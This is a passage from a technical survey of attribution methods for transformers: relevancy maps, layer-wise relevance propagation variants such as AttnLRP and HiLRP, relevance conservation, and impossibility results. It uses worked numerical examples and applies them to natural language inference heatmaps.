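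They prove that the rescaled scores always add up to $S$ and that each input's total lies between 0 and $S$. The second property keeps the numbers stable but has a drawback they don't discuss. When an input's total is negative, the formula reverses the sign of all its scores. The input of −999, for example, lowered the sum and got a negative score under the plain rule, but after rescaling it has a positive relevance of almost one half. The proof therefore doesn't establish that positive relevance marks support for the label. Later relevance-propagation methods follow conservation more strictly. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), which Chefer and Wolf co-wrote, criticizes the earlier methods for overlooking the encoding of word positions.

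### From relevance to a relevancy map

Chefer and colleagues do not carry the relevance all the way down to the words and use that as the heatmap. In each layer $b$, they take the relevance $R^{(b)}$ that reached the attention weights and multiply it, entry by entry, by the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$ of the target class with respect to those weights. They set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

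$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}} \left( \nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)} \right)^+$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means setting negative values to zero. The method then multiplies these matrices across the layers, as in rollout, and takes the CLS row. The heatmap omits the entries for CLS and SEP, leaving one score for each token of the two sentences.

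A model with two layers and only three tokens, CLS, *smiling* and *frowning*, is enough to show the last steps. In the later layer, let the CLS row be (1, 0.1, 0.3). The 1 comes from the identity matrix, and the other entries are the relevance that CLS receives from *smiling* and *frowning*. The other two rows of this layer don't matter, because the classifier reads only the CLS vector. In the earlier layer, let the matrix be

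$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.5 in the bottom row is relevance that *frowning* receives from *smiling*. The score of each word is the CLS row of the later layer times that word's column in the earlier one:

- *smiling*: 1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30
- *frowning*: 1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.35

The full CLS row is (1, 0.30, 0.35). Half of the 0.30 for *smiling* comes through *frowning*, although CLS takes little directly from *smiling* in either layer. Counting such indirect routes is useful for NLI, where a model may first compare a premise word with a hypothesis word and pass only the result to CLS. But the heatmap shows only a separate score for each word, so a reader can't tell that half of the score for *smiling* depended on *frowning*.

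The 0.5 comes from a gradient of the final class score, which already includes everything that happens in the later layer, so multiplying the layers is not an application of the chain rule. The chain rule would need a factor that measures how *smiling* affects the vector at *frowning*. The final scores are therefore no longer shares of a conserved total (the row above adds up to 1.65), and no theorem relates them to the logit.

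The size of the gradients also affects the heatmap's pattern. If every entry in the example except the 1s were ten times smaller, *smiling* would get 0.0165 and *frowning* 0.035. The route through *frowning* would then supply only 9% of the score of *smiling* instead of half, because its contribution is the product of two small numbers. Chefer and colleagues describe the network's output as a vector of probabilities, and when a model is almost certain, the gradient of the probability is much smaller than that of the logit. Using the probability instead of the logit therefore brings in a comparison between labels and can also change how much weight indirect routes get.

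The code can also differ from the published formula. In *BERT orig lrp*, a copy of the BERT program on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the function that multiplies the layers first divides each row by its sum. In the example, this changes the later layer's CLS row to (0.71, 0.07, 0.21) and the earlier layer's bottom row to (0, 0.33, 0.67). Both words then get 0.175, so *frowning* no longer scores higher.

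### What clipping removes

The method sets negative values to zero, or clips them, before averaging over heads. Suppose a layer has two heads, and the products for the connection from *frowning* to CLS are +0.6 in one and −0.6 in the other. To first order, one head raises the contradiction score through this connection and the other lowers it by the same amount. Clipping changes the values to 0.6 and 0, so their mean is 0.3, whereas averaging before clipping would give 0.

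That could be where the 0.3 in the later layer of the example came from. If it were 0 instead, the CLS row of the product would be (1, 0.15, 0.05), and *smiling* would be three times as important as *frowning*. In that case, clipping has put *frowning* ahead because of a connection with no net effect. Such disagreement between heads seems likely to be common in base BERT, which has 12 heads per layer, but how often it changes the ranking of words would have to be measured.

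Chefer and colleagues separated positive from negative contributions because, they argued, rollout mixes the two, so a token can get a high score from contributions that should have cancelled out. Clipping removes the negative contributions from the map but does not let them cancel the positive ones. The map therefore shows where support for a label exists, but not how strong the negative contributions were.

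A relevancy map has no negative scores, so a word that the model ignored and a word that strongly opposed contradiction can both appear blank. Computing a second map with entailment as the target can help, and may be enough in a two-class task. With three labels, however, a word can lower the contradiction logit without raising either of the other two, and then no map of a single logit would show it. Later polarity tests check directly whether the words that such methods highlight support the prediction.

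### Replacing relevance with attention

The second version is simpler and covers more kinds of model. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, which they presented in 2021, replace the propagated relevance in each layer with the attention weights themselves:

$$\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}} \left( (\nabla A \odot A)^+ \right)$$

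The method starts with the identity matrix, $R = I$, and updates $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$ at each layer, from first to last. This gives the same product of layers as before, so for a model like BERT the only change is that $A$ replaces $R^{(b)}$. The method needs only the attention weights and their gradients, whereas relevance propagation requires special code for every operation in the network.

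The new quantity is also easier to interpret. It is gradient × input with an attention weight as the input, so it estimates how much the class score would fall if that weight were set to zero and nothing else changed. Attention weights are never negative, so the sign depends only on the gradient. The method no longer uses the positive-contribution rule or the rescaling that caused reversed signs, but it still uses clipping and multiplies gradients from different layers.

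The paper's main purpose was to explain models with two kinds of input, such as a photo and a question about it. Some of these join the text and image into one sequence, just as BERT joins premise and hypothesis, and the single update rule is enough. Others keep two streams and connect them by co-attention, in which the queries come from one stream and the keys and values from the other. For these, Chefer and colleagues maintain four relevancy maps, one for each combination of text ($t$) and image ($i$). The maps within a stream start as the identity matrix, and those between streams start at zero because no information has crossed yet. When the text attends to the image, the map from image to text grows by

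$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top} \bar{A}\, \bar{R}^{ii}$$

The factor $\bar{R}^{ii}$ accounts for the information each image region has already received from other regions, and $\bar{R}^{tt}$ does the same for words. The bars mean that Chefer and colleagues first rescale each map so that what a token received from its own stream counts as much as the token itself. They rescale because multiplying by gradients usually makes the accumulated values small. The image may also carry information it received earlier from the text, so they add $\bar{A} R^{it}$ to the text map.

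An encoder-decoder model, in which one network processes the input and a second generates the output from it, needs only three maps. They cover the encoder, the decoder, and the connections from encoder to decoder. The third map is the heatmap, with a row for each output position. An NLI classifier built on BERT doesn't need multiple maps, but a model that takes a photo as its premise and processes the photo and text in separate streams would, as would an encoder-decoder language model that writes the label as text.

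### The original evidence

Chefer and colleagues tested the first version mostly on images, using 50,000 ImageNet photos and ViT-base, a transformer that cuts a picture into patches and treats them as tokens. In one deletion test, they masked pixels from most to least relevant and measured the model's accuracy as the masked share rose from 10% to 90%. A good heatmap should make accuracy fall quickly, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. They then masked the least relevant pixels first, in which case a larger area is better. In a separate test on 4,276 images, they measured how well each heatmap matched the outline of the labelled object by dividing the overlap of the two regions by their union.

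The table gives the results in percent for heatmaps of the predicted class, with the second version's deletion results from the later paper added.

| Heatmap | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM on the last layer's attention | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
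| Relevance propagated to the input | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Relevance of the last attention layer | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Relevancy map, first version | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Relevancy map, second version | 17.32 | 54.61 | – |

The first version did better than all the earlier methods on every measure. Chefer and colleagues describe its lead in the deletion tests as large, but its lead over rollout was only three points in one test and one point in the other. Rollout doesn't depend on the class, so most of what raises scores on these tests can't be class-specific. A faithful heatmap can also score badly on the overlap test. If a model recognizes cows by the grass around them, for example, its heatmap should highlight the grass, which would lower its score. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a heatmap should cover the whole object or only the few places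 that determined the label.

The evidence that the maps respond to the target class is better. When Chefer and colleagues explained the correct label instead of the predicted one, the first version's scores improved from 17.03 to 16.04 and from 54.16 to 55.04. The relevance of the last attention layer, without gradients, scored 19.64 and 50.49 for either label. On photos of a dog and a cat, or an elephant and a zebra, the relevancy map moved from one animal to the other with the label, while the maps from propagated relevance alone hardly changed. So the gradient supplies the class information, even though relevance propagation also starts from the chosen label.

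The ablations, which removed parts of the method, support this. Using the attention weights instead of their gradients worsened the two deletion results to 18.23 and 52.88. Using only the layer closest to the output, without multiplying across layers, gave 18.01 and 52.43, so tracing indirect routes helped a little on images. Using only a layer near the input was much worse, giving 27.33 and 37.42. Removing the propagated relevance, as the second version does, made one result slightly worse and the other slightly better. The propagated relevance, the most elaborate part of the first method, therefore contributed almost nothing to the deletion scores on ViT.

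In the second paper, Chefer and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing question words or image regions from 10,000 examples in VQA, a dataset of questions about photos. With VisualBERT, which joins text and image into one sequence, deleting the most relevant words first gave an area of 31.66 for the second version, 33.91 for the first and 40.77 for rollout. With LXMERT, which uses co-attention, the two versions were nearly equal on words, at 21.61 and 21.68, but the second did better on image regions. Accuracy stayed above zero even when every question word was deleted, because the models could still guess from the photo. An NLI model that has learned to answer from the hypothesis alone would likewise keep some accuracy if one deleted the premise.

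For encoder-decoder models, they used DETR, which draws boxes around the objects in a photo, and turned its relevancy maps into object outlines. The average precision was 13.1 for the second version, 7.2 for the first and 0.1 for rollout. They counted an outline as correct if its overlap with the true outline was at least 0.2, instead of the usual 0.5, because at a stricter threshold the other methods did barely better than chance.

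The first paper's only quantitative test on text used BERT-base and the Movie Reviews dataset. The model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and annotators have marked the passages that justify each label. Chefer and colleagues took the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens of each heatmap and compared them with the marked passages using token-level F1 (token-F1). The relevancy map scored highest at every number of tokens, but agreement was low for every method, with F1 no higher than about 0.25.

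This test measures plausibility, and the paper's appendix shows how it can reward the wrong behaviour. The annotators marked whole sentences, so a method that correctly left out the words opposing the label would lose recall. The relevance of the last attention layer highlights both positive and negative words in a sentence, whichever class is being explained, and Chefer and colleagues note that this gives it an advantage in the comparison.

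The appendix also shows heatmaps of individual reviews. Rollout mostly highlighted the SEP token, and the relevancy map was the only method that found support for both classes. In one review, the tokenizer split *joyless* into *joy* and *less*, and the relevancy maps assigned the two pieces to opposite classes. This may accurately reflect how BERT processed them, but a reader who thinks in whole words would find it odd.

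Neither paper tested NLI. Chefer and colleagues left the entailment and question-answering tasks in the same benchmark to future work, saying that their inputs exceed BERT's limit of 512 tokens. SNLI's captions are far shorter, so nothing in the method prevents its use on them.

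## Relevance rules that conserve the score, and what proofs establish

The scores in a relevancy map do not add up to the logit, because the method multiplies and clips quantities from different layers. Other researchers have required the score to be conserved all the way down to the words. Under this requirement, if the contradiction logit is 3.1, the token scores must add up to 3.1, and a score of 0.8 for *frowning* means 0.8 of those 3.1 points. Conservation is difficult to achieve in a transformer, and it does not show whether the heatmap is faithful.

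### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Most of this work builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to score image pixels. Voita, Talbot and colleagues adapted it to the transformer in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), but only to rate attention heads, so they stopped the propagation before it reached the words.

LRP starts with a relevance equal to the logit of the target class, whereas the first relevancy maps start with 1. It then applies a rule for each kind of operation. For a linear layer with inputs $x_j$, weights $w_{ji}$, biases $b_i$ and outputs $z_i$, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use a form that has worked well for language:

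$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{z_i + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_i)}\, R_i, \qquad z_i = \sum_j x_j w_{ji} + b_i$$

This is the proportional rule from the previous section with two additions, the bias and the small constant $\epsilon$. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, the bias is 2, and the output and its relevance are both 4. With a negligible $\epsilon$, each input receives exactly what it contributed, for a total of 2, and the bias absorbs the other 2. The words' scores can therefore add up to the logit exactly only if all biases are zero. Arras and colleagues suggest setting the biases to zero to check the code.

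The constant $\epsilon$ prevents very large scores when the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3, 1 and −3.99 and no bias, the output is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 would split into 300, 100 and −399. An $\epsilon$ of 0.09 reduces these to 30, 10 and −39.9, but they add up to only 0.1, so most of the relevance is lost. In practice $\epsilon$ is far smaller, and it matters only when the output is close to zero.

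An activation function such as GELU has one input and one output, so LRP passes the relevance through unchanged. Attention and layer normalisation need new rules, and the methods below differ in which rules they use.

### Where gradient × input breaks conservation

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) starts from gradient × input. In a linear layer without a bias, the gradient is the weight, so gradient × input and the proportional rule give the same scores. One can therefore treat gradient × input as a form of LRP and check, for each operation, whether the inputs receive as much relevance as the outputs had.

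Their first proposition concerns attention heads. Position $i$ receives $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} x_j$, leaving out the value matrix, which is a linear step. Let $m_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ be the matching score that the softmax turns into the weight $a_{ij}$. A token can receive relevance as the one attended to, $R(x_j)$, or as the one whose query is doing the attending, $R(x'_i)$. The totals obey

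$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(y_i) + 2 \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(m, x) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is the covariance of matching scores and embeddings, with position $i$'s attention weights as the probabilities. Conservation fails whenever the last term is not zero. Ali and colleagues expect a covariance because the network computes the matching scores from the embeddings.

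Suppose, for example, that each embedding is a single number. *Frowning* has the value 1 and attends to two premise words, *smiling* with the value 1 and *camera* with the value −1. The matching score is the product of the two words' values, so the scores are 1 and −1, and the softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head's output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. When this output is the score to explain, gradient × input gives 1.09 to *smiling*, 0.09 to *camera* and 0.42 to *frowning*. The total is 1.60, more than twice the output. The covariance is 0.42, so the total equals the output plus twice the covariance, 0.76 + 2 × 0.42. The total exceeds the output because each premise word is counted for both its content and its effect on the attention weights, and *frowning* is also counted for its effect on the weights.

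Ali and colleagues state the proposition for matching scores and embeddings whose weighted means are zero. That assumption is unnecessary, because the general equation in their appendix reduces to the same covariance without it. The example above has a mean of 0.76. The proof also assumes that the matching score is a pure product of the two embeddings. This assumption matters more because the equation is not exact for BERT, which adds biases to its queries and keys.

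The second proposition concerns layer normalisation:

$$\sum_j R(x_j) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the constant that prevents division by zero in the normalisation. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, about one millionth of the relevance remains, because normalisation removes scale. The vectors (3, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 4) have almost the same normalised output, so shrinking the input barely changes the output until the input is close to zero. Gradient × input uses the local slope to estimate the effect of this shrinking, and that slope is nearly zero.

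BERT adds each token's word, position and sentence vectors, then immediately normalises the sum, separately for each token. The proposition therefore implies, although Ali and colleagues don't say so, that gradient × input computed on that sum gives every token a score of almost exactly zero. Multiplying the gradient by the word vector alone gives a nonzero score, but it is just the negative of what the position and sentence vectors would together receive. This may partly explain why gradient × input did poorly on BERT in the tests by Bastings and colleagues.

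### Treating attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues make both operations linear for the purpose of the explanation. They treat the attention weights as fixed numbers, and likewise the factor by which layer normalisation divides. The LRP rule for linear layers then applies to both. For an attention head it becomes

$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{x_j a_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} a_{ij'}}\, R(y_i)$$

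In the example, *smiling* gets a relevance of 0.88, *camera* gets −0.12 and *frowning* gets 0, which add up to the output of 0.76. The query side gets no relevance because a constant has no inputs to pass it to.

To implement this, the programmer only has to mark the weights and the normalising factor as constants for the backward pass, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and then compute gradient × input. On a transformer trained on the film-review sentences of SST2, the resulting scores added up to nearly the model's output, with small deviations that Ali and colleagues attribute to biases. Rollout, attention flow and the second version of the relevancy map did not conserve the output on the same data. On a model that classified handwritten digits, the total scores from plain gradient × input tended to fall as the output rose.

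Another test, used for text, starts from a sequence of unknown-word tokens and restores the original words, most relevant first. If the heatmap is good, the probability of the correct class should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. The table gives some of the results.

| Heatmap | SST2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Hate in tweets | Emotions in tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
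| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.516 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.659 | 0.554 |
| Relevancy map, second version | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.762 | 0.675 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 | 0.675 |
| Constant normalising factor only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement came from the rule for layer normalisation. Also holding attention constant raised the SST2 result by only 0.001, and holding only attention constant was slightly worse than gradient × input on IMDB. The attention rule helped more in a second test, which removed the least relevant words first. Adding it to the normalisation rule reduced the error on SST2 from 1.78 to 1.56. The case for holding the normalising factor constant is much stronger than the case for holding attention constant.

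Their text tasks were all sentiment, hate or emotion classification, not NLI. A model can often detect sentiment from a few words without comparing one passage with another, so these benchmarks provide little evidence about a rule that leaves out the query-key comparison.

Ali and colleagues also used the scores to look for bias in DistilBERT's sentiment predictions, by explaining the difference between the positive and negative outputs. Names such as *lee*, *barry* and *coen* pushed the prediction most towards positive, and *saddam hussein*, *castro* and *chan* were among those that pushed it most towards negative. They preferred this method to inserting names into template sentences because those sentences might be out of distribution. Relevance with a fixed unit is well suited to comparing a word's scores across many sentences, but the comparison still depends on how the rules divide the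 total.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, say the constant-attention rule brought a considerable improvement but object that it avoids the softmax instead of explaining it. Their method, AttnLRP, sends relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. It keeps the constant normalising factor, which they derive by expanding the normalisation around zero.

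AttnLRP first splits the relevance of the product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two. The paper shows that Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same split. AttnLRP then propagates the weight's half backward through the softmax using gradient × input.

The softmax step does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by treating part of the softmax output as a bias. If all matching scores are zero, the softmax still produces equal weights, such as 0.5 each for two words, which can't be due to the scores. In LRP, the biases of linear layers can already absorb relevance, so Achtibat and colleagues allow the same for the softmax.

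The three methods give quite different results on the earlier example. The last row follows from AttnLRP's rules, with the matching score's relevance also split equally between its two factors. Entries are rounded.

| Method | *smiling* | *camera* | *frowning* | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.60 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |
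| AttnLRP | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

AttnLRP assigns *frowning* some positive relevance for the match, but the softmax's bias absorbs 0.17 of the output's 0.76. The methods also differ on *camera*, whose relevance is negative with constant attention, close to zero with AttnLRP and positive with gradient × input.

Achtibat and colleagues evaluated AttnLRP on Llama 2 for film reviews and next-word prediction, on two other language models for question answering, and on vision transformers. According to Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP did better than the constant-attention rule in those evaluations. Arras and colleagues also tested both methods on subject-verb agreement, and found that which one did better depended on the model.

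Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, measured how much relevance is lost in vision transformers. In their ablation, AttnLRP retained 0.29 of the relevance mass and the constant-attention rule retained 0.82. They therefore made constant attention the default in their method, HiLRP, and describe AttnLRP's output as a heuristic with enhanced contrast. But on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax located the object better, even though its conservation error was more than twice as large. These results are for images, and the losses could differ for BERT on sentence pairs.

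HiLRP also covers newer vision transformers that merge image patches between stages or use other forms of attention. It divides every network into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two computed inputs, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. If each operation conserves relevance, so does any sequence of them. This proof applies to tokens inside the network and leaves out biases and stabilising constants. Nishankar and colleagues report larger deviations from conservation at the pixels, which they attribute to the rule used for the patch embedding and convolutions.

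They compared HiLRP with AttnLRP on five of these networks, without adding rules to AttnLRP for the operations it doesn't cover. The table gives the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object, followed by the total relevance at the input divided by the logit, which should be 1.

| Network | AttnLRP: on object | AttnLRP: total | HiLRP: on object | HiLRP: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
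| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

Nishankar and colleagues argue that the AttnLRP columns hide a failure, because the usual localisation score doesn't detect that the total has collapsed. This is a fair criticism of the score, and they add that even a fixed blob in the middle of the image does very well on these large, central objects. But the table gives little reason to think that a correct total makes a heatmap highlight the right region. HiLRP itself preserved only 13% of the logit on EfficientViT-B1 and still placed its highest score on the object in 96% of images.

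### Many divisions have the same total

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that many decompositions conserve relevance, and say that a faithful one should also approximate the original function as closely as possible. Conservation alone is a weak requirement, because a heatmap that assigned the whole contradiction logit to the full stop would satisfy it at the input level.

Rules that follow the network's computation are more sensible than that, but they can still disagree. Suppose a matching score is $f = xy$, with $x = 2$ from the premise and $y = 3$ from the hypothesis, so the score is 6.

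| Method | Premise ($x$) | Hypothesis ($y$) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Hold $x$ constant | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Hold $y$ constant | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 3 | 3 | 6 |

For gradient × input, the slopes are 3 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, so both products are 6. Averaging the slopes along the path from (0, 0) halves them, so integrated gradients gives each input 3. For Shapley values, the input added second gets the whole 6, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 3.

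Only gradient × input fails to conserve the score. The other methods assign the premise 0, 6 or 3, and conservation is no reason to prefer one of these. Requiring symmetry would rule out the two unequal divisions, but that would be another assumption about how to share credit for an interaction. The zero baseline is an assumption too. With a baseline of (1, 1), both integrated gradients and Shapley values give 2 to the premise and 3 to the hypothesis, which add up to the score's change from 1 to 6.

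The scores that break conservation still give the correct effect of each removal, as they did for the product of *smiling* and *frowning*. A method can therefore give correct information about a model without conserving the score. The L2 norm of the gradient also does not conserve the score, yet it found the planted token almost every time in the tests by Bastings and colleagues.

Conservation is still worth checking. Ali and colleagues argue that without it, a heatmap may over- or under-represent some attention heads. A programmer can also detect a missing rule when the total is far from the logit, as happened with the five vision networks. But a correct total is not evidence that the relevance is divided correctly among the words.

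### What constant attention leaves out of a comparison

The choice of division matters particularly for NLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate. None of these papers tested NLI, so the following is an inference from the rules. If a rule treats the attention weights as constants, it assigns no relevance to the product of a query at *frowning* and a key at *smiling*, so neither word receives relevance for matching the other. Both words can still receive relevance for the content they pass on, and *frowning* can also receive it through the residual connection.

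Suppose a head detects pairs of opposites and moves a signal from the premise word, *smiling*, to the hypothesis word, *frowning*. The contradiction depends on both words, but the constant-attention rule gives *smiling* all the credit for the signal. If the head attends in the other direction, from *smiling* to *frowning*, the rule credits *frowning*. A heatmap could therefore show a strong premise word and a pale hypothesis word because of the direction of attention alone. A reader might conclude that the model hardly used the hypothesis, even though replacing *frowning* with *grinning* would change the label.

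The size of this effect in a trained NLI model is an open question. BERT can also compare words in the feed-forward network at one position, after attention has brought their content together there. The LRP rule for linear layers can then divide the relevance between those words. To measure the omission, one could take premise-hypothesis pairs in which changing one hypothesis word changes the label, and check whether AttnLRP consistently gives that word more relevance than the constant-attention rule does.

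Arras and colleagues note that methods which decompose the logit tend to make parts of the model linear, for example by holding attention constant, while gradient methods avoid this simplification but explain the logit's derivatives instead of its value. For NLI, decomposition methods risk leaving out the comparison between the sentences, and gradient methods risk counting it more than once. AttnLRP is a compromise between the two, but it does not conserve relevance exactly.

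### When only positive contributions count

A relevance rule can conserve total relevance exactly and still produce almost the same heatmap for every label. Leon Sixt and colleagues, in *When Explanations Lie* (2019), traced this problem to methods that modify backpropagation, especially those that let only positive contributions through. As relevance passes down through many such layers, its pattern converges and retains less and less information about the later layers.

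A network with two units per layer shows why. Suppose that at each layer, the first unit passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second, while the second unit passes 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. Each unit's shares add up to 1, so relevance is conserved. Suppose also that an explanation of contradiction starts with all relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of entailment starts with all of it on the second.

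| Layers passed | Starting from contradiction | Starting from entailment | Difference in first unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.008 |

The difference between the two explanations shrinks to 30% of its size at every layer, and both approach (0.571, 0.429). After 12 layers they differ by less than one part in a million. The final pattern depends on the shares in the lower layers and hardly at all on the label, so replacing the upper layers would barely change the heatmap.

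This argument assumes that the shares are non-negative and that the layers mix relevance between units. If each unit passed all its relevance to the unit directly below, the difference would not shrink. Residual connections slow the shrinkage by letting some relevance bypass the mixing. If half of the relevance in the example did so at each layer, the difference after 12 layers would be about 0.006, which is small but ten thousand times larger than before. Negative shares can prevent the convergence altogether. If each unit passed on shares of 1.5 and −0.5, the total would still be conserved, but the difference would double at every layer. The label would keep its influence, but the scores would become very large and cancel each other out.

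The result therefore doesn't apply equally to all these methods. Sixt and colleagues point out that the problem arises only when a method modifies backpropagation, so plain gradients and methods that only observe the model's outputs are exempt. LRP with constant attention does modify backpropagation, but it keeps negative contributions, so the argument from non-negative shares doesn't cover it. The result applies more to the first version of the relevancy map, which propagates relevance with a positive-contribution rule, though its gradient factor makes the map depend on the label again. HiLRP falls between these two because it gives positive weights extra influence without removing the negative ones. Nishankar and colleagues report that its maps do depend on the learned weights.

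*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these methods by proposing that their heatmaps represent the input information the model used in its decision, rather than a score for each input. The paper notes that such maps have helped detect spurious correlations, and objects that earlier theories describe the methods' odd behaviour without predicting anything new. This reading makes it less surprising that maps for different labels look alike, since an NLI model may well use *smiling* and *frowning* to reject entailment as well as to accept contradiction. But accepting it means giving up the claim that the heatmap explains why the model chose one label over another, which is usually what users want to know.

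### Limits on complete and linear attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, attributions that are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. This result does not depend on positive-only rules. Attributions are complete if the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. The paper's examples are integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The tasks covered include describing the model's response near a given input and identifying spurious features.

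Completeness can be uninformative even for a model with a single input. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the actual input $x = 2$. A complete attribution must give the input a score of 1, whether the output at $x = 2$ is still rising, has levelled off, or is falling after an earlier peak. We therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output.

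The result holds only if the model class is rich enough. If we knew the model was a straight line, we could infer from the same score that its slope was 0.5 everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily meet this condition. It is less clear whether the theorem covers LRP, because LRP's scores depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. But the single-input example uses only completeness, so it would also apply to an LRP rule that passed the whole output to the input.

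The theorem proves that these methods can fail, not that they usually fail on trained models. A method might still work well on the functions that BERT learns from SNLI, but only experiments can show that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) interprets such failures more sympathetically, tracing many of them to unstated choices such as the baseline or a modified propagation rule. It argues that the failure occurs when people use an attribution to answer a question it was not designed for. A complete attribution accounts for the difference between the output and a baseline output, so there is no reason to expect it to describe the slope.

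That defence is reasonable, but it leaves the user to state the question precisely. Bilodeau and colleagues draw a similar lesson, and add that once the question is concrete, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. For instance, to test whether a model's contradiction label for the example depends on *smiling*, one could replace that word with many others that fit the sentence and count how often the label changes.

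## Case studies: what heatmaps show on entailment and contradiction

Several papers use heatmaps of individual NLI predictions to infer how the model reached its label. They use gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients over attention weights and other methods related to relevance propagation, rather than relevance propagation itself. Their examples show what to look for in a heatmap for each label, and how easy it is to read too much into one.

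### One premise, three labels

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, studied ESIM, a recurrent network trained on SNLI. ESIM reads each sentence with an LSTM, computes a similarity $e_{ij}$ between every premise position $i$ and hypothesis position $j$, uses these similarities as attention, and reads the result with a second LSTM. Ghaeini and colleagues measured how strongly the score $S_y$ of the predicted label responds to each similarity:

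$$\text{saliency}_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S_y}{\partial e_{ij}} \right|$$

They combined the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses, all of which the model labelled correctly.

| Hypothesis | Label | Most salient pairings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A kid is taking a nap in the garden | Contradiction | *is playing* with *taking a nap*, and the garden in both sentences |
| A kid is having fun in the garden with her family | Neutral | *kid* with *her family* |
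| A kid is having fun in the garden | Entailment | *kid is playing* with *is having fun* |

The attention maps looked much the same for all three hypotheses, but the saliency maps differed clearly. Ghaeini and colleagues concluded that attention shows how the model aligns the two sentences, and saliency shows which parts of the alignment matter for the decision.

The pairings are sensible, but the comparison changes both the hypothesis and the target class, so we can't tell which one changed the map. Computing the saliency of all three labels for one sentence pair would separate the two effects. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a match supports or opposes the target class. The match between the gardens could support contradiction, by indicating that both sentences describe the same scene, or oppose it, because shared words often go with entailment.

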